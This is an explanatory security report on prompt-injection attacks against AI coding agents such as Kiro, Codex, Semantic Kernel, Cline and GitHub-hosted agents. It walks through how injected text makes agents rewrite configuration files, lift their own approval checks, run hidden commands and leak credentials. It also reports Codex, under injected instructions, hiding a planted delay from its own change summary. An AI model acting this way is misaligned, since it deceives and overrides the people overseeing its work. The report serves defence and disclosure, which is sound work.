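*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), written for the security company Cymulate, reports that Kiro's file-writing tool could change this file without approval. The hostile instruction could be in a project's README, a code comment or a page Kiro found through a web search. After Kiro added the attacker's task, the next time the developer opened the folder, the command ran with their permissions.

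VS Code and editors based on it guard against hostile tasks by asking whether the user trusts a folder before running anything from it. This works reasonably well against a malicious project downloaded from the internet, because the malicious file is already there when the user is asked. But the user answers only once. Kiro could add a task weeks later, and the editor would treat it as part of the trusted folder.

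The attack works only if the developer gives Kiro a request that leads it to the hostile text and later reopens the folder. Developers do both all the time, so the requirement offers them little protection. The severity rating in GCVE (2026), which lists user action as required, is still more exact than Cymulate's description of the attack as "zero-click".

The Kiro and Copilot flaws have the same CVSS 3.1 entries except for the attack vector, which Amazon classed as network for Kiro and Microsoft classed as local for Copilot. That difference alone is why Kiro's flaw scores 8.8 and Copilot's scores 7.8, although the attacker's text can come from the internet in both cases.

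Cymulate dates its Kiro finding to 2 February 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Kiro, published its advisory on 2 June. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) identifies the cause as insufficient restrictions on the file-writing tool, gives version 0.11 as the fix and offers no workaround for older versions. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, Kiro now requires the user's explicit approval before it changes files such as tasks.json.

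### A separate Kiro flaw without a CVE number

Kiro could also change its list of MCP servers. Fishbein (2026) describes this flaw in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, a July article for the security company Intezer based on work with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. Fishbein and Segal prepared a web page that looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in text too small and pale for a person to notice. Kiro asked the user for permission to fetch the page. Once the user agreed, Kiro fetched it, changed mcp.json in the user's home folder and started the program named in that file.

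In some tests, Kiro warned the user that the configuration had changed and asked for approval, but it loaded the new configuration whatever the user answered. Cursor had made a similar mistake with its suggested edits, showing the user a choice that no longer affected the outcome.

The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. It may succeed less often in everyday use. In the demonstration, the developer told Kiro to fetch the page and follow the instructions on it, which presumably made Kiro more likely to obey the hidden text than a request for a summary would have. Fishbein also notes that Kiro sometimes summarized the page and ignored the hidden text. Still, an attacker who publishes a page can wait for many visitors and needs only one success.

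Intezer submitted the report on 11 February 2026 through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports. The report reached AWS's disclosure team on 6 March, and on 3 April AWS replied that the latest release contained a fix, without giving the version number. The researchers confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe. Amazon decided not to issue a CVE number, so a company that tracks flaws by CVE number could have missed this one. Any company that installed a current version because of the June advisory would have received both fixes.

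Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes tests Rehberger ran on the day Kiro first became available in 2025. He found that injected text could make the agent add to its list of permitted commands or register a malicious MCP server, problems Amazon could have anticipated.

### Why file writing looked safer than running commands

A coding agent changes files constantly, and asking the user to approve every change would make it tiresome to use. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, warns that users who see too many approval requests may get into the habit of approving them without reading them.

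Vendors also had a sensible reason to treat shell commands as more dangerous than file edits. A command can delete data or send it to a stranger before anyone notices. An edit to a source file normally does nothing until someone runs the program, and the developer can inspect or undo it before then.

This reasoning depends on the developer having time to review a change before it takes effect. Changes to configuration files don't allow that time, because the editor acts on them automatically, either immediately or when the folder next opens. Editors had this feature long before they had agents, when the person changing the settings was usually the developer. An agent following injected instructions can make the same changes, and the editor cannot distinguish them from the developer's own using the file alone.

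Injected text can also get harmful code to run through ordinary source code. If it makes the agent add harmful code to a test, that code will run when the developer runs the tests. Many developers do this without reading every line, and some let the agent run the tests itself. But the developer has a chance to notice the change. In the Cursor attack, even a developer who read the suggested edit carefully and rejected it could not stop the command.

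Relying on the model to ignore hostile text is not enough. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot's chat extension with several models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that user confirmations are still necessary for now, which makes it important that the agent can't turn them off.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

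Two of these attacks used mcp.json, and in April 2026 the company OX Security argued that the underlying problem was in the Model Context Protocol itself. It objected to the protocol's local transport, STDIO (standard input and output), in which the host runs whatever command a server's configuration entry contains.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributes more than ten CVEs rated high or critical to this single root cause. The affected products include web applications such as Langflow, which are at risk if someone other than the owner can supply the entry. OX Security also says it ran commands on six production platforms.

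Those tests are stronger evidence than the totals in the title. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* treats the problem as serious but calls the download figure unverified and notes that automated build systems and mirrors inflate such counts. A download also doesn't show that an attacker can influence the installed program's configuration.

According to OX Security, Anthropic confirmed that the behavior was by design, called the transport a secure default and said that developers were responsible for checking the input. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that this wording comes from OX Security. Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected", and the company did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

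The phrase "secure default", if Anthropic used it, reasonably describes the network route, because a web page can't connect to a server that uses this transport. OX Security's complaint is about an earlier step, when the host decides which program to start.

According to Patch Day Alert, the security company ARMO defended the design, arguing that starting a local MCP server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, which can also run code on the developer's machine, and that developers should examine both with the same care. The comparison works when the developer chose the server, but it is much weaker for Cursor and Kiro, where injected text added the entry.

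In practice, the disagreement is over who must add the missing check. If the transport is at fault, Anthropic and the other maintainers of the development kits should restrict which commands the kits start, and one change could protect many products. If the behavior is expected, each product's developers have to keep untrusted text out of the configuration. Experience with the kits' protection against DNS rebinding suggests building more of the protection into the kits, since many developers don't change the default settings. But a useful restriction would be hard to define, as it was for MCP Inspector's proxy.

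Changing the protocol would also have left much of the problem unsolved. An attacker could run commands through Copilot's approval setting or Kiro's tasks.json, neither of which involves MCP. The editors needed to protect all the files that control what they execute, and their vendors could add that protection without waiting for a decision about the transport.

### Instruction files and the NVIDIA demonstration

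Some configuration files contain only advice for the model. AGENTS.md, for example, describes a project's coding conventions to Codex and similar agents. The agent treats the file as trusted context, so instructions that an attacker adds to it carry more authority than a stray comment in the code would. The file also remains after the task ends, so it can influence later tasks.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this kind against Codex. The Red Team wrote a malicious software library and a small program that used it, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access.

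When Codex built the program, the library ran, detected the environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the instructions in that file, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the greeting unchanged. It also added a code comment instructing AI summarizers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the proposed change omitted it. A reviewer could have found the delay by reading the code, but the summary alone would have given no reason to suspect anything.

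NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI replied on 19 August that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, because a compromised dependency (a library the program relies on) can already run code. It said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment.

OpenAI's reply is convincing about this particular harm. The malicious library could have delayed the program directly wherever the program ran, or edited the source file during the build. Using the agent mainly helped the attacker because the agent can adapt a change to code the attacker has never seen, and the misleading summary makes the change harder to notice. The change would also remain in the project after someone removed the library.

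The reply applies less well when the attacker can write to AGENTS.md without already running code. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported a demonstration of persistent prompt injection against Codex through a writable AGENTS.md. OpenAI responded by hardening its repository workflows and documenting the file as untrusted input. The documentation helps developers decide who may edit the file, but the file is useful only if Codex still reads it as guidance.

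### Keeping the settings out of the agent's reach

The most direct remedy is to store the settings that control the agent where the agent can't write. A setting that turns off approval doesn't need to be in the project folder. If the editor accepted it only from a protected location outside the project, neither an injected instruction nor a downloaded project could change it.

Limiting the agent to the project folder would have protected the copy of mcp.json in the home folder, but not Copilot's approval setting or Kiro's tasks, which were inside the project. NVIDIA therefore recommends limiting which files agents can write, especially configuration files, and using separate security software to protect the most important ones from tampering.

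Some settings have to be in the project because a team shares them. For these, the user needs to confirm each change before it takes effect. Kiro's current documentation, AWS's *Privacy and security*, lists protected paths that include the whole .vscode folder and any file named mcp.json, in any location. This should also cover the mcp.json file that Cursor uses.

Kiro asks the user before changing one of these protected files, and writes nothing unless the user agrees. It does this in both supervised and autopilot mode. For ordinary files, supervised mode saves changes to disk and lets the user review them when the agent has finished its turn, while autopilot mode applies them without review. If the user refuses a change to a protected file, the agent skips it and continues with the rest of the task.

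A list of protected files can be incomplete, as OpenClaw's hand-maintained list of settings was. AWS's list doesn't include AGENTS.md. According to the documentation, shell commands also follow a separate approval policy, so a command the user has already marked as trusted might change a protected file without using the file-writing tool. Only a restriction enforced by the operating system would cover every program the agent starts.

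As a further check, before the editor starts a program named in a configuration file, it should show the user the exact command and wait for an answer. It should ask again if the command changes. This would protect the user even if the agent found an unexpected way to edit the file. The agent must not be able to answer the request itself or turn it off through another setting. Agents seldom have a good reason to add a server or an automatic task, so users would rarely see these requests and would have more reason to read them.

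## Semantic Kernel and command-line agents: model output handed to an interpreter

In the attacks on Copilot, Cursor and Kiro, the agent changed a file that the editor later acted on. Other programs pass the model's output directly to an interpreter, such as Python or a command shell, which executes text as code. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, passed search terms this way, so injected text could run commands (CVE-2026-26030, CVSS 9.9). Command-line agents have a related weakness when they use a command's name or text to judge whether it is safe. Developers can prevent much of this by writing the command themselves and letting the model supply only a few checked values, but this isn't practical for agents whose job is to run code.

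This mistake dates back to the first popular agent libraries. LangChain had a calculator component that used a model to turn a mathematical question into Python and then ran the result (CVE-2023-29374, CVSS 9.8). NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that the design relied on the prompt to restrict the model to mathematics. A user could ask for other code, and the component would run it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists versions up to 0.0.131 as vulnerable.

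A few months later, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) reported another way to run code through LangChain, using a library that evaluates numerical expressions written as text. Even an evaluator built for arithmetic can therefore be dangerous. After assessing dozens of AI applications, NVIDIA's AI Red Team still counted running model-written code without enough isolation among the most serious recurring problems.

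### Semantic Kernel: a city name that became code

In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel. The first affected agents that used the framework's search tool with a database held in memory. To demonstrate it, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. An ordinary search has four steps:

1. The user asks for hotels in Paris.
2. The model calls the search tool and supplies "Paris" as the city.
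3. Semantic Kernel inserts the city into a line of Python that tests whether a hotel is there.
4. Python evaluates the line, and Semantic Kernel uses the result to select hotels.

The third step did not keep the city separate from the code around it. If injected text led the model to supply Python code instead of a city, that code became part of the line and ran on the agent's host machine. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt opened the calculator. SQL injection works the same way.

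Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and added a validator. It accepted only one kind of expression, rejected any that contained a name from a list of dangerous functions, and removed Python's built-in functions before evaluation. Microsoft's researchers got past it because the list didn't cover every way to reach a dangerous function in Python. The other two checks didn't stop them because a permitted expression could still call functions that weren't built in.

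Version 1.39.4 of the Python package restricts filters mainly through a list of what they may contain: comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a set of safe functions. The only name a filter may use by itself is the one for the record it tests. The developers kept a list of forbidden attributes as an extra layer.

A search by city needs no evaluator, since a program can compare each hotel's city with the requested one directly. Semantic Kernel kept an evaluator, presumably because it also accepts filters that developers write themselves.

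Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the fix to 10 February and the advisory to 19 February, so users had almost three months to update before Microsoft published the details. Microsoft also recommends against using the in-memory database in production in the advisory, which GitLab reproduces. If developers follow this advice, there are fewer serious targets.

Microsoft reports no real attacks. But installing the update doesn't reveal whether someone exploited the flaw earlier, so Microsoft advises owners to search their records from the vulnerable period for signs such as the agent's process starting a command shell. If they find any, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the agent could use.

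### A file-transfer function that the model could call

The second flaw (CVE-2026-25592) was in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), is dated 6 February. A plugin let the agent run Python in an isolated cloud sandbox, while helper functions on the host machine moved files in and out. The developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool, which made it available to the model. One parameter set where the host would save the file, and the function accepted any location.

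An injected instruction could make the model write a program inside the sandbox and then download it to a folder whose contents Windows runs when the user signs in. The download function worked outside the sandbox, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the sandbox itself. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function could copy private files, such as the keys used to log in to other machines, from the host into the sandbox.

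Version 1.71.0 removes the mark, so the model can no longer call the download function. Developers can still call it from their own code, but the new version resolves the path to its actual location and checks that location against a list of permitted folders. Microsoft added similar protection for uploads, but developers have to turn it on.

Both flaws came from trusting a value because the model had supplied it. Microsoft recommends treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as though an attacker had written it.

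### Command injection in MCP servers

The interpreter may also be in a separate program that the agent calls. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a command injection flaw that Snyk Labs, a security company's research group, found in aws-mcp-server (CVE-2025-5277). This MCP server has a tool that runs commands for Amazon's cloud services. The tool didn't confine the model's input to a single Amazon command, so text added to the input could start a second command of any kind.

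An attacker often can't connect to such a server, because it runs on the developer's own machine. In the paper's example, the attacker instead puts an instruction in a repository file. The developer includes that file in a coding assistant's context and asks for a list of the company's storage folders. The model picks the right tool but adds the attacker's command to the input, and the server runs both the requested command and the attacker's.

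The server's developer could stop the second command, whichever model the agent used, by starting Amazon's program directly instead of through a shell. The model could still request any Amazon command the developer's credentials allow, including one that deletes data, so the server would also need to restrict those commands.

### mcp-remote: a hostile server supplies the string

In the mcp-remote vulnerability (CVE-2025-6514, CVSS 9.6), the attacker's string reached the interpreter without passing through a model. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that the package became popular because applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor initially supported only local MCP servers. These applications started mcp-remote as though it were a local server, and it relayed their messages to a remote one.

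If the remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of the login page. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed any valid URL they received to the operating system to open, but a URL can also refer to a program on the user's machine.

The damage depended on how each operating system opened the address. On Windows, the library that mcp-remote used to open addresses passed it to PowerShell, a command shell, and JFrog's researchers could make PowerShell run any command. On macOS and Linux, the library used no shell, and the researchers could still start programs but had little control over their arguments. Removing the shell would therefore have reduced the harm on Windows without fixing the flaw. The client also has to check that the address leads to a web page.

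The attacker could be the owner of a malicious server, or someone on the local network who intercepted an unencrypted connection to a legitimate one. Encryption protects against interception, but not against a malicious server. The package's maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16.

### Approved commands with dangerous options

Command-line agents often run some commands without asking, such as those that search files or show a project's history. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports tests of three popular agents in 2025. In each one, the researchers used a single prompt to run code of their choice without the user's approval. The company didn't name the agents because it was still coordinating disclosure.

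Most agents the company has examined start approved programs without a shell, which prevents an attacker from adding a second command. But many don't check the options that follow the program's name, and some ordinary developer tools have options that write a file or start another program. In an attack called argument injection, an attacker supplies such an option to turn an approved search into code execution.

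The three agents had different defenses:

- The first had a broad list of approved commands, including one that runs a project's tests, and did not restrict their options.
- The second had a shorter list. It blocked options known to start other programs and asked before creating files, but its filter didn't cover every approved program.
- The third gave each tool its own handler, a piece of code that builds the command from the model's input. The model supplied only a search term, but the handler put it where the search program could mistake it for an option.

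The handler in the third design only needs to put a separator, two hyphens (`--`), before the search term. Many command-line programs treat everything after this separator as data, so the program will search for the term whatever it contains.

The second design is much harder to repair because its developers would have to know every option of every approved program, and these programs have hundreds of options between them. Blocking all options would make the programs much less useful. Trail of Bits therefore considers a list of safe commands fundamentally flawed unless the agent also has a sandbox. It ranks a sandbox as the best defense, followed by handlers and then lists.

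The researchers typed their prompts directly into the agents. They say the same prompts also work when placed in code comments and repositories, which would make them useful to an outside attacker, but they don't report how often the prompts succeed this way.

### Filters that read a command differently from the shell

Some agents pass a whole line of text to a shell because developers' commands often use shell features. These agents may first check the line against a list of dangerous patterns.

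Before running a line, a shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any commands nested inside the line. For example, `echo $HOME` prints the location of the user's home folder, though that location doesn't appear in the command. A filter that checks only the original text is therefore checking a different command from the one the shell will run. Adding more patterns to the filter doesn't solve this, because the same command can be written in too many ways.

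Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, describes tests for this weakness in 11 open-source agents. The security company found it in Hermes Agent, then chose ten other popular agents to test. Where an agent had a filter, the researchers ran test commands through the filter's own code. They also attempted full attacks by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read hostile content, then checking whether a marker file had changed.

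| Defense | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the command's text with patterns | 3 | Nearly all test commands got through |
| Splits the command into words, then compares the text | 2 | 2 of 13 got through one filter and 4 of 18 the other |
| Has no filter and asks the user | 3 | No protection once the user turns approval off |
| Runs commands in a container | 2 | No protection once the user turns the container off |
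| Interprets the command's structure before judging it | 1 | None of 21 ran without permission |

Adversa reports that ten of the 11 agents were exploitable, but only five had filters that the test commands got past. The other five were vulnerable when the user had turned off a protection. This is a weaker criticism of their design, though Adversa notes that people often do this for unattended work. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) omits this distinction and describes the whole result as a way past command filters.

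A successful attack also required the model to produce the harmful command. Sonnet refused direct requests for the command but produced it when it appeared to be a routine part of building the project. Adversa used only this model for the full attacks and ran them all on macOS. It did not test commercial agents or filters that use a second model to judge commands.

### What Continue does differently

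The resistant agent was Continue, a coding assistant that runs inside an editor or from the command line. It splits a command into the same parts the shell would and judges those parts. It applies the same rules to any command nested inside another. It asks the user about any command that contains a variable or sends its output to an interpreter, and it refuses a fixed list of destructive commands regardless of the user's settings.

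Continue's default mode blocked or asked the user about all 24 harmful commands in the full attacks. SC Media writes that it "successfully blocked all tested bypasses", but in many cases Continue left the decision to the user. Adversa also acknowledges that the design still misses some nested commands and many harmful options of ordinary programs. The second gap is the weakness that Trail of Bits exploited.

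The drawback is that Continue often interrupts users for approval, even for harmless commands that mention the home folder or create a folder named after the current month. Adversa itself argues that approval prompts are a poor defense because people turn them off when they slow the work. This objection partly applies to Continue, because its command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the prompts. In that mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and Continue blocked the other six.

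Continue's approach is still better than pattern matching, because it asks the user when it can't assess a command. An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so it would have to refuse such commands, including many harmless ones.

### Building a command from checked values

Developers can avoid judging commands if the model never writes one. Suppose an agent helps a support team by showing the latest lines of a server's log. A shell tool could do this, but so could a function that accepts only the name of a log and a number of lines:

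```python
import subprocess

LOGS = {
    "web": "/var/log/web.log",
    "database": "/var/log/database.log",
}

def show_log(name, lines):
    if name not in LOGS:
        raise ValueError("Unknown log")
    if type(lines) is not int or not 1 <= lines <= 500:
        raise ValueError("Choose a whole number from 1 to 500")
    return subprocess.run(
        ["/usr/bin/tail", "-n", str(lines), "--", LOGS[name]],
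        shell=False, capture_output=True, text=True,
    )
```

The program is always `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The model chooses a log from a list and can't supply its own file path. The number must be an integer within a fixed range. The function passes the arguments to the program as a list, with no shell, so nothing can split one argument into two or interpret it as another command. The two hyphens are unnecessary here because the developer wrote both file paths, but they would matter if the model could supply free text.

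Checking a value's type doesn't always stop an attack. In the attack on Semantic Kernel, the malicious "city" was text, which is the type the search tool expected. If a value has to be free text, the program must handle it only as data at every step, as a parameterized query does. NVIDIA's Red Team recommends a similar approach for choosing actions, in which the application determines the intended action from the model's output and matches it to a fixed set of permitted functions.

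These measures prevent code execution but not every misuse. An injected instruction could still make a model call a payment tool with a valid account number and amount. NVIDIA therefore recommends limiting each call to the lowest privileges of anyone whose text is in the prompt. If the prompt contains a stranger's bug report, the agent could do only what that stranger may do. This protection is strong, but it would prevent a coding agent from fixing the bug, since the stranger has no permission to change the code.

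### Agents that have to run general code

A coding agent has to build programs, install packages and run tests, and its developers can't write a separate function for every command a project might need. Even a fixed command that runs the tests will execute whatever code the tests contain. A data-analysis agent may write a new program for each question. In both cases, the code is the model's output, so developers can't check it against a small set of allowed values.

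Some agents now call their tools by writing code. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies a design introduced by Anthropic and Cloudflare in which the model writes one program that calls several MCP tools. To summarize a very large spreadsheet, for example, the program reads the file in a separate environment and returns only the totals to the model. In tests with ten MCP servers, the design greatly reduced the amount of text the model had to process and the time a task took.

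The same researchers identified 16 classes of attack on the design. In one, a malicious tool puts instructions in an error message. The agent passes the message to the model for help correcting the program, and the model may write the attacker's code into the next version.

Typed arguments can still protect each tool that such a program calls. A coding agent can also use narrow functions for routine tasks and keep the shell for work that needs it. But checking arguments cannot make general code safe, so these agents need a sandbox that limits what the code can reach.

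## Cline and other coding agents in build pipelines: a GitHub issue as the entry point

Some coding agents run on a server with no developer present to approve their commands. On GitHub, a stranger may be able to start one by opening an issue. In February 2026, an unknown attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of the coding agent Cline. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had publicly explained how an issue title could expose that credential. Researchers have since disclosed related flaws in products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub.

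### How an issue starts an agent

A build pipeline, often called CI/CD, is a set of automated jobs that run when something happens in a code repository. GitHub's service for running these jobs is GitHub Actions. Maintainers write workflow files that specify which events start a job and what steps it performs. The event may be a new issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). GitHub runs the job on a machine called a runner.

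Microsoft notes that GitHub designed these workflows for predictable tasks such as running tests. Maintainers now also use agents in them to answer issues and review pull requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each provide an action, a ready-made step that runs their agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's action and 1,600 to Google's.

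Such a job usually holds at least the agent's key for the model provider and a token from GitHub that lets the job act on the repository, for example to post a reply. Maintainers can limit what this token allows, and they can give the job other secrets, such as the credentials for publishing a release.

GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from jobs triggered by an outsider's pull request, because the outsider's code might steal them. Jobs triggered by an issue can have access to those secrets. This was fairly safe when jobs ran only the maintainers' scripts, but an agent with a shell can turn the text of an issue into commands.

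### From an issue title to Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent, and its makers report five million installations. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow in which Claude read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. Maintainers can restrict Anthropic's GitHub action to people with write access to the repository, but Cline's maintainers let anyone with a GitHub account trigger it and gave Claude access to a shell.

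Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from an issue to a release in five steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title, and the workflow inserts the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the instruction and installs the attacker's software package. The package's setup script runs on the runner.
3. The script puts altered files in the repository's cache, where jobs keep downloaded libraries for later jobs to reuse.
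4. A scheduled job that builds Cline's nightly test release loads the altered files, so the attacker's code now runs in that job.
5. The code steals the nightly job's publishing credentials, and the attacker uses them to release an altered Cline.

Claude could not have examined the setup script first, because the package installer runs it automatically.

In his *Post-mortem* (2026), Saoud Rizwan of Cline explains that the issue-reading job could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. However, it shared a cache with the nightly job. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if it isn't configured to use caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but an attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, and then add replacements.

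Cline had separate credentials for its nightly releases, but these could also publish the main product. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, tie each credential to a publisher rather than to one extension. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can restrict a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and main releases.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

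Khan tested the beginning of the attack in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key for the model. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan had used the cache technique in earlier disclosures to other projects, but does not report using it against Cline's live repository or taking its credentials.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times, including a message to its chief executive, and then published his account on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication, 39 days after the report, and later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

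Someone else may already have broken in. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that matched the traces of an open-source tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials.

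Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. To confirm the deletion, staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Within about eight hours, Cline had released a clean version and revoked the exposed token.

The altered package contained the same program as the previous release, plus an installation script that added OpenClaw to the user's machine. ThreatCluster's *Theregister Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines* reports more than 4,000 downloads, a figure that can include downloads by automated systems. Cline audited its editor extensions and found no unauthorized releases.

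The newest version of OpenClaw on 17 February still had the password-guessing flaw that OpenClaw fixed later that month, so Rizwan's claim that OpenClaw poses no security risk is too reassuring. But the script only installed OpenClaw, and an attacker could not exploit the flaw until someone set up and started its gateway. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, also considered the overall impact low. The attacker could have used the same script to run much more harmful code on every machine that installed the package.

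It remains uncertain how the attacker got the token. Rizwan presents the issue workflow as the cause, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed the method. Khan calls the workflow the most obvious way in for whoever altered the cache, but doesn't claim to have proved it. If the theft caused the nightly job failures, the attacker had the token before Khan's article appeared.

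An attacker could also have learned of the weakness elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* describes an earlier warning from Aikido Security about agents that read issues while having access to powerful tools. Aikido said its tests showed that at least five Fortune 500 companies were at risk.

### Comment and Control: GitHub as the route out

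In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed Comment and Control, a set of attacks on three more products: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan put instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments, and the agents revealed credentials from the jobs they were running in. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him.

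According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the attacker received the stolen credentials through GitHub itself and did not need a separate server. Blocking connections to unknown servers would not prevent this, since the agent has to contact GitHub to do its work.

According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, three defaults made Anthropic's reviewer vulnerable: it inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, did not restrict Claude's tools, and let Claude's process inherit the job's environment variables, including secrets. Removing unnecessary tools and secrets would have limited the damage even if Claude followed instructions in the title.

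The attack on Copilot required someone to assign an issue to Copilot. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not show on the page. A maintainer could therefore read the issue, find nothing wrong and start the agent. Restricting who can start an agent does not protect against instructions that the person starting it cannot see.

Mosregtoday's *Университетские хакеры взломали Claude, Gemini и Copilot, а IT-гиганты промолчали* reports how the companies responded. Anthropic raised its severity rating to 9.4, paid Guan $100 and added a warning that the tool was not protected against injection and should review only trusted pull requests. Google paid $1,337. Copilot's owner first said the problem was already known, then paid $500. None of the companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so users of older versions could easily have missed the problem.

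Anthropic's warning is accurate, but owners who follow it lose one of the tool's most useful applications, which is reviewing pull requests from strangers. Open-source projects receive many of these, and they most need a security review.

### The Black Hat findings of August 2026

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own GitHub repositories. He disclosed the flaws in late July and demonstrated the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. eSecurity Planet reports that the repositories used the default configurations, so other projects could have the same weaknesses.

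| Agent | Setting or default at fault | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The workflow approved commands that looked safe and published their output | Run commands, read files and steal Anthropic and GitHub credentials | Several patches and bounties; CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI | The software did not enforce a restriction on commands that the owner had configured | Steal a GitHub token and possibly alter Gemini CLI itself | A 10.0 severity rating and new trust rules for unattended use |
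| Codex | Stages of a workflow shared a folder, and the sandbox left AGENTS.md writable | Plant instructions that later stages would follow | Separate stages in OpenAI's repository and documentation of the file as untrusted |

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and blames the software that approves and carries out the model's tool calls. In Anthropic's workflow, for example, approving a read-only command and publishing the agent's replies were each reasonable on their own, but doing both could publish a secret.

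In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) reports Meged's account of the common cause. Each product marked something as safe at one stage, and a later component then used it with more authority than the original check had accounted for. In the Codex workflow, for example, one stage could write the AGENTS.md file, and the next would treat it as guidance from the maintainers.

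One of the three Claude Code flaws, CVE-2026-54316, let an attacker steal an API key, but it was harder to exploit because the attacker also had to misuse an outside service, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). The vendors fixed all the reported flaws before Novee published the details.

Anthropic needed several rounds of fixes. Meged says each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he then found another way to get secrets out. He does not consider the patches careless. But a job that reads outside text and sends replies can leak secrets in many ways, and blocking them one at a time is less reliable than removing the secrets from the job.

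Updating the agents may not protect every project that uses them similarly. For instance, OpenAI separated the stages in its own workflow, but other projects have to make that change themselves.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) indicates how common such weaknesses are. The researchers scanned 13,392 workflows that used AI actions and, after manual review, judged 496 (about 4%) exploitable. The scan covered actions that only return text from a model as well as those that run a full agent. In 419 of the workflows, an attacker could influence a later script through the model's output.

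### Pull requests that contain their own configuration

A pull request can give an attacker more influence than an issue because it can include files that configure the agent. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* describes such a flaw in Claude Code Action before version 1.0.74. The action downloaded the proposed code, read the list of MCP servers in it and enabled them all. An attacker could therefore choose a command to run by editing this list, as in the attacks on Cursor and Kiro, but without having to get a model to make the edit.

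Isbarov and colleagues studied instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. The workflows they tested loaded these files from the pull request before the agent began its review. An attacker could use them to make the agent overlook a harmful change or reveal a credential. Newer models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description, but these files reach the model with more authority.

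The researchers tested the attacks by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. The workflows used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations tested. In a separate comparison of 69 possible attack routes, 14 succeeded, and the workflow's own restrictions or other conditions stopped the other 55.

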